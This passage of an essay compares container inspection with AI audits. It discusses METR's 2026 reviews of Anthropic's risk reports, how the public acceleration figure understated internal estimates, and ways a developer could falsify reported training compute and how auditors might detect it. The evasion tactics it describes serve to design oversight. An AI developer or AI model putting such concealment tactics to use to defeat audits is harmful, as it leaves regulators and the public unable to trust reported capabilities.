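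A deficiency can be an undeclared chemical, a badly secured load or a mistake in the documents, so these figures don't mean that a tenth of shippers lie. Inspectors also have good reason to choose boxes that look suspicious, which would push the rate up. The Maritime Executive's *WSC Warns 11 Percent of Containers Have Safety Issues* (2025) applies the 11% rate to an estimated 250 million containers a year and gets 27.5 million with potential problems. That estimate would be reasonable only if the inspected boxes were a fair sample of the rest, which seems unlikely.

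Even so, a fire breaks out on a container ship about every 17 days. Schuler (2026), in *Containership Fire Breaks Out Every 17 Days*, links these fires to misdeclared and undeclared dangerous cargo, though not every fire has that cause. Shipping lines have started their own safety programme to improve cargo screening, so they evidently don't think government inspections are enough.

Standard container sizes had spread around the world decades before any of these problems came under control, and standardizing sizes did nothing to solve them. Declared weights became more reliable when a treaty required verification and containers without a verified weight were kept off ships. To check the cargo itself, carriers still depend on inspectors, who open a tiny fraction of containers. The 93,000 inspections amount to about one for every 2,700 containers shipped worldwide, although other countries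 inspect containers without reporting to the series.

### An auditor inside Anthropic

AI has no equivalent of port inspectors, but METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 shows what an inspection can find. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) said publicly that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

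METR calculated from one indicator in the private report that research was moving 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have given readers a better idea than "less than two". *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

The public sentence wasn't false, since 1.97 is less than 2, and it would have passed any check for format. A format that required a central estimate and a range might still have helped, because readers would have seen how close to two the company thought the value was. However, only someone with the private report could have known that the public version left this out.

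In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

This review was part of a larger investigation of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied internal data and held about 15 interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it received, which included measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, the computation used in each area, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

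METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

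According to Mowshowitz, adding recent internal models to the data raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, so someone without access to those models would have seen a smaller speed-up. But when METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR's two possible explanations, according to Bot Mutiny, are that Anthropic's older scores were too low or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

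METR worked from records and staff explanations from Anthropic. Brinsa notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. In shipping terms, METR compared the declaration with the shipper's packing list but didn't open the container. The comparison revealed a gap between what Anthropic published and what it believed. It would not have exposed a false figure in the internal records, though nothing in METR's findings suggests there was one.

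Readers of the November assessment can't see most of the key evidence that METR saw, because Anthropic redacted it. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR quotes Anthropic's stated aim of removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

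Anthropic's reason is plausible, but the public is left to trust METR's judgment on the central question. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a role at Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had checked that person's work.

The terms of METR's work have varied a good deal, even with the same company in the same year. In September, METR (2026) assessed the model Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined another part of the August report for METR (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

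| Work | Main evidence | Anthropic's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and ten working days of access to the model | Could review and edit METR's draft |
| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact; did neither |
| Research acceleration, November | Eleven weeks of internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact non-public information; redacted most of the key evidence |

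It would be hard to accept a shipper being allowed to veto or edit the inspection report on its own container. Jurkovic and colleagues say they didn't change any conclusion during Anthropic's review, and METR has published unwelcome findings before. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with too few people and badly framed questions. No schema would have caught this problem, because it was in the report's argument.

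A reader who sees only METR's name on a report can't tell which of these arrangements applied to it. A common format could include fields for the auditor's evidence and the developer's rights over the text, and both would be easy to fill in. METR already discloses them in its introductions.

All of this also depended on Anthropic's consent. When METR's staff reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in 2025, they did not expect their methods to withstand a developer trying to game them, whereas a port inspector has to assume that some shippers are trying to game the inspection.

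### Checking a claimed amount of computation

METR could confidently rule out faster growth in training computation as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration because it had the company's data. But suppose a developer wants to hide how much computation it used. Larch-2 took 1.08 × 10^26 operations, just above California's threshold, and its developer reports 9 × 10^25.

The simplest check is whether the figures in the report agree with one another. This would catch a careless developer, but a careful one can adjust them all. For example, it could report 104 days of reinforcement learning instead of 130, on the same 20,000 chips at the same speed, and reduce the reported total compute to match.

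Records that the developer doesn't control are harder to adjust. The whole run used about 105,000 megawatt-hours of electricity, while the false report accounts for only 87,500. An auditor with the power company's bills could ask what happened to the other 17,500. If the developer had rented its chips from a cloud company, the auditor could use those invoices instead. Like the first weighing method, this check starts with a reading for the whole and doesn't rely on the developer's list of the parts.

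A data centre seldom does only one kind of work, so the developer could say that the missing electricity was used to answer customers' questions or run small experiments. To test that explanation, the auditor would have to account for all the work done on those chips over several months. METR planned a related check at Anthropic, on how the company divided its computation between improving capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped it partway through, before METR reached any conclusion.

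An auditor could also repeat part of the training. Suppose the developer saves a copy of the model's parameters at 1,000 points during the run and registers a hash of each copy at the time, so that it can't invent them later. The auditor then picks 20 of the intervals between copies, reruns the training for each and checks that it ends up with nearly the same parameters. This would take about 2% of the original computation. If the developer had faked a tenth of the intervals, the chance of catching at least one would be:

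1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

If the developer had instead hidden all the extra training in a single interval, an auditor who reran 20 intervals at random would find it only 2% of the time. But the parameters would probably have changed more than usual in that interval, so the auditor should also rerun the intervals with the largest changes.

In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a method along these lines called "proof of learning", but other researchers soon found ways to forge the proofs. This is partly because the same training steps can give slightly different results on different chips, so the auditor has to allow small differences, which a forger can exploit. Reinforcement learning would be even harder to repeat when the model practises on websites or other software that has since changed. Repeating the run also can't reveal an abandoned attempt.

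Chip makers might one day build hardware that produces a signed record of its own use. An auditor could then add up the records, much as a terminal adds up the weights of its containers. This would work only if the developer could not tamper with the chips in its own building and the auditor knew about every chip used. Nobody seems to have shown publicly that this works for a frontier training run, or to have rerun part of one for an auditor.

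For now, the practical choice is to combine the developer's logs with outside records and interviews. That could probably expose a developer that had left out most of its reinforcement learning, but it probably could not show whether a model was 8% above a legal threshold or 10% below it, particularly if people disagreed about which operations to count.

### Why company accounts are easier to check

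Investors faced false reports in a standard format long before AI. The law generally requires companies listed on a stock exchange to have an independent auditor examine their accounts. The auditor samples invoices, counts inventory and asks banks to confirm the company's balances.

These checks work because most entries in a company's books have a counterpart in somebody else's. If a company claims that a customer owes it a million dollars, the customer should have a record of the debt. A training run has fewer outside records, mainly those kept by suppliers of electricity, chips and cloud services. A test score has none, but an auditor with access to the model can run the test again, whereas an accountant can't repeat last year's sales to check them.

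Financial auditors also have legal duties, and in the United States a public board inspects the firms that audit listed companies. AI auditors have no comparable supervisor, and most of their access comes from contracts that the developer can decline to sign. Financial auditors also have a conflict of interest, since the companies they examine pay them. METR avoids this by refusing payment, but it still needs the developer's permission to come back.

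Audited accounts can still be false. Wirecard, a German payments company, received clean audit opinions for years before it admitted in June 2020 that €1.9 billion on its balance sheet probably did not exist. The money was supposed to be in bank accounts in Asia, and the fraud came to light when the banks denied holding it. An AI auditor that accepts a developer's training logs without comparing them with anyone else's records could make the same mistake.
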